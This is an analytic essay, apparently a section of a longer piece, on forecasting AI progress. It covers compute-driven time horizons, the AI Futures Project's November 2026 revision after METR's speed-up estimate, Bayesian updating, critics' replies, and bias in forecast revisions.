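If compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI models can complete takes twice as long to double. OpenAI projects that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under this rule, models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the simple trend. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

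A test of part of the model used two families of open models, each with the same algorithms at different sizes. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the model requires, though they levelled off somewhat at the top. The rule also assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

Progress has since been faster than their baseline. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach one-month tasks in autumn 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. But the rule is still useful for estimating the effect of a chip shortage today. If compute growth halved immediately, the doubling time would rise to 7.2 months, and the horizon after a year would be about 86 hours, almost the same as on the slower path in the mixture.

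Regulation might also slow progress. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released them. A company that can't release a model may still use it for research, so such restrictions would slow AI's effects on the world more reliably than they would slow the growth of its capabilities.

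A deliberate slowdown could delay AI progress, and some forecasts leave that possibility out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI systems able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an overall probability, a reader has to include the chance of a slowdown. If the chance of arrival in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown, and there were a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. Arrival in 2027 would then be slightly less likely than not, even though the forecaster's view of the technology had not changed.

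The slow tail is easy to overlook in an average. If the slower path in the mixture were a complete stall at 27 hours, the mean would fall only from 482 hours to 470, and the median would not change. But the chance that, a year from now, AI could still do no more than three or four days' work would rise from zero to 20%, which would matter greatly to anyone who had invested expecting it to do more.

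## How a surprise should change a forecast

The weights in a mixture forecast are partly guesses, so forecasters have to change them when something unexpected happens. The AI Futures Project did this publicly on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The project had published a new version of its forecasting model in August, so its team could work out how unlikely they had considered this result.

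### The milestones and the size of the surprise

The model predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would lead a company to choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The company's human researchers might still be of some use. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

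METR attributed 80% of a doubling to AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of at least that large a speedup by November below 4%.

Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had then given even odds that a SAR would arrive before 2029. All of them now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had judged that events overall were moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they think these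 are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Six estimates of one date

The paper uses several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive. Most of the simple ones extend a recent trend and ignore any further acceleration from automation.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its ability to choose worthwhile experiments) | July or September 2027 |
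| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if an explosion through software happens | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

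These dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so one error in that data could shift several dates at once. In August, the forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that three ways of predicting an Automated Coder gave similar dates, but they had to revise their forecasts less than three months later.

The last date in the table comes from the full model, with its equations and the original ranges for its uncertain quantities unchanged, but counts only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A further test kept only runs that also had a speed-up of about 1.2 in May. That moved the dates later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than the first set of matching runs typically had.

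Filtering works well if the true explanation is among the model's runs. Otherwise, the remaining runs match the evidence for the wrong reason. In the median matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Yet Epoch AI had found that two models from mid-2026 were poor at inventing a new training method. The speed-up might instead have come from AI helping with coding more than the authors expected, a possibility Davidson (2026) also raises in *Updates from METR report*. In that case, AI could have sped up research a lot while still being far from ready to direct it, and February 2027 would be too early.

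The AI Futures Project looked for mistakes in both the model's numbers and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of its leading candidates concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. The group had revised a related assumption a year earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A significant reason was that the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. METR's finding is about that same period, so the revision may have been a mistake.

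### How far to move

A result that had a 4% chance under a model does not by itself show that the model is wrong, because such results should happen about once in 25 times if the model is right. The forecaster also needs to know how likely the result was under other models.

Suppose a forecaster has 80% confidence in a model under which a result had a 4% chance, and 20% in a rival under which it had a 40% chance. When the result occurs, the forecaster multiplies each confidence by the matching chance, which gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the first model and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the rival. Confidence in the first model falls to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.08), or about 29%. The size of the fall depends on how much likelier the result was under the rival, here 10 times. If it had been equally unlikely under both models, confidence in the first would have stayed at 80%.

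But forecasters outside Anthropic only read METR's estimate of a speed-up, and Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence behind it. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 90% of the time if it were real and 11% of the time if it were not. The chance of such a report is then about 14% under the first model and 43% under the rival. The report is therefore about 3 times as likely under the rival, compared with 10 times for the speed-up itself, so confidence in the first model falls only to about 57%.

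The next table shows how this would change a forecast if the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 were 15% under the first model and 70% under the rival. All these numbers are invented.

| | Confidence in the first model | Chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 80% | 26% |
| After it, if the report is certainly right | 29% | 54% |
| After it, allowing for error | 57% | 39% |

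Two people who start with the same beliefs could therefore read the same report and end up on opposite sides of 50% only because one trusted it more.

### Replies to the revision

Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project by about this much. He thinks the revision went in the right direction but too far, and he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks that many of those who changed their forecasts in November were making up for having ignored earlier evidence. In his first response to METR's report, he called the finding consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about themselves.

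If someone already believed the companies' statements, they had less reason to change their forecast in November. METR's report still added some evidence, because an outside organisation had looked at internal data, but such a person should have adjusted their forecast only for that new evidence.

Davidson now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he thinks it only moderately more likely that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The first step now looks much stronger to him, and the other two only a little stronger. A doubling of the pace of progress is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute, but it doesn't test his more moderate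 view that a shortage of compute could cap progress at several times today's pace.

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the fullest dissent, arguing that people are revising their forecasts too quickly, although Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually dispute that step, because they think AI will still need data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report was about equally likely whichever side is right and should not change anyone's mind on this question.

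Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as they say. His explainer used a sevenfold speed-up, but he now calculates that if that were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. The 98% figure fits a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of headcount, so it takes 49 times as many people to work seven times as fast.

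OpenAI similarly asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. By the same rule, the headcount answer implies that frontier AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, since the square root of 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.29. In the model Tadepalli uses, that gain would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The survey does not refute METR's estimate, because it leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave and was done at a different company from the one METR studied. But researchers may find it easier to judge what they would trade for a tool than how many times faster it makes them.

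Others accept that Anthropic's progress sped up but doubt that AI was the cause. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong page, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, without much help from AI in its research. If so, METR's result would be likely even if the feedback loop were weak, and it would be weak evidence about the loop's strength. However, METR had seen Anthropic's internal evidence and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

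A similar dispute followed on 24 November, when METR published an analysis of how quickly OpenAI's models had been getting better at predicting text. The data show a jump around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong user called gw (2026) replies that OpenAI may have failed for two years to scale up training on text prediction, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw is not certain this happened, but thinks METR should have ruled it out before considering a more dramatic explanation.

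Naam, who wrote on 21 November, gives more weight to how models perform at work. He calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google find internally. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in either the scenario or the METR trend. This is evidence against the forecast of TED-AI by 2028, which requires AI to do messy work in every field. It is less direct evidence about how fast Anthropic's researchers work, because people could still be doing the parts that models fail at.

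### Why small changes move dates by years

Mowshowitz observes that small differences in how quickly things accelerate can make a dramatic difference to when a milestone arrives. A simple formula from the August update shows how. The authors assume that the extra speed software engineers get from AI, beyond their normal speed, doubles at regular intervals. They expect an Automated Coder when engineers work 20 times as fast as they would without AI:

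months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. That leaves 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Here are the dates for other plausible values:

| Doubling time | Present speed-up of 1.5 | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | March 2028 | November 2027 | June 2027 |
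| 5 months | October 2028 | May 2028 | September 2027 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | February 2029 | March 2028 |

The dates span more than two years, and the evidence available in August could not rule out any of them. An April survey of Anthropic's staff found an average speed-up of 4, while METR's February data gave figures as low as 1.04, which METR thought were too low. With a speed-up of 1.04 and a five-month doubling time, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030.

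A small change in belief can thus produce a large change in a forecast date. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he had shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

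### Saying in advance what would count

The AI Futures Project could measure its surprise because it had published probabilities for how much AI would be speeding up progress. Most forecasters give only a date, so they can later decide that almost any result fits. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader asked how sensitive the dates were to possible events, and suggested that impressive new models would move them a lot and the opinions of AI company staff only a little. The reply confirmed this but gave no numbers. A more useful answer would give the probability of a specific result under each view of the future. The forecaster could then calculate the revision before seeing the result, when there is less temptation to explain it away.

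In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that very fast progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but this had not happened. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

Written predictions also make it easier to find a specific mistake. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on easily checked software tasks were around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while its author had expected them to be about four times as long. This pointed to faster progress, but because the error was in the estimate for easily checked work, the forecaster could correct that estimate without assuming the same gain in work that is hard to check.

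### Revisions in one direction and in both

Forecasters who use all their evidence should not expect their next revision to raise or lower the forecast on average. If they did, they should already have changed it. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, and there is a 40% chance that the next report will raise this to 45%. Otherwise, the report must lower it to 20%, because 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. The rule is exact for probabilities and roughly right for median dates. A long run of large revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecasts were biased, while revisions in both directions look more like ordinary noise.

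The AI Futures Project has moved both ways:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | The new model predicts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | His median moves to November 2027 |
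| November 2026 | All the authors expect a SAR in 2027 |

The first row comes from a note that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added to *AI 2027* to correct the impression that they were sure of the year. The last three revisions were all towards earlier dates. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence of bias. The revisions also share a partial cause, faster progress in coding.

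The evidence of bias is stronger for forecasters who started further from the truth. Todd found that nearly every group except company leaders had been too slow over 18 months.

The size of each revision matters as well as its direction. A forecaster who gives a 12% chance of a breakthrough over the next year, spread evenly across the months, should lower it by about one percentage point after each month without one. Eleven small downward revisions would not show bias, because a breakthrough in any of those months would have led to a very large upward revision.

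Forecasters can also be biased in which evidence they respond to. Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who moved their predicted date a year earlier because of that report should probably have moved it somewhat later when Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration. Anyone who expects their next revision to be towards an earlier date should make part of that revision now, enough that news in either direction would surprise them equally.
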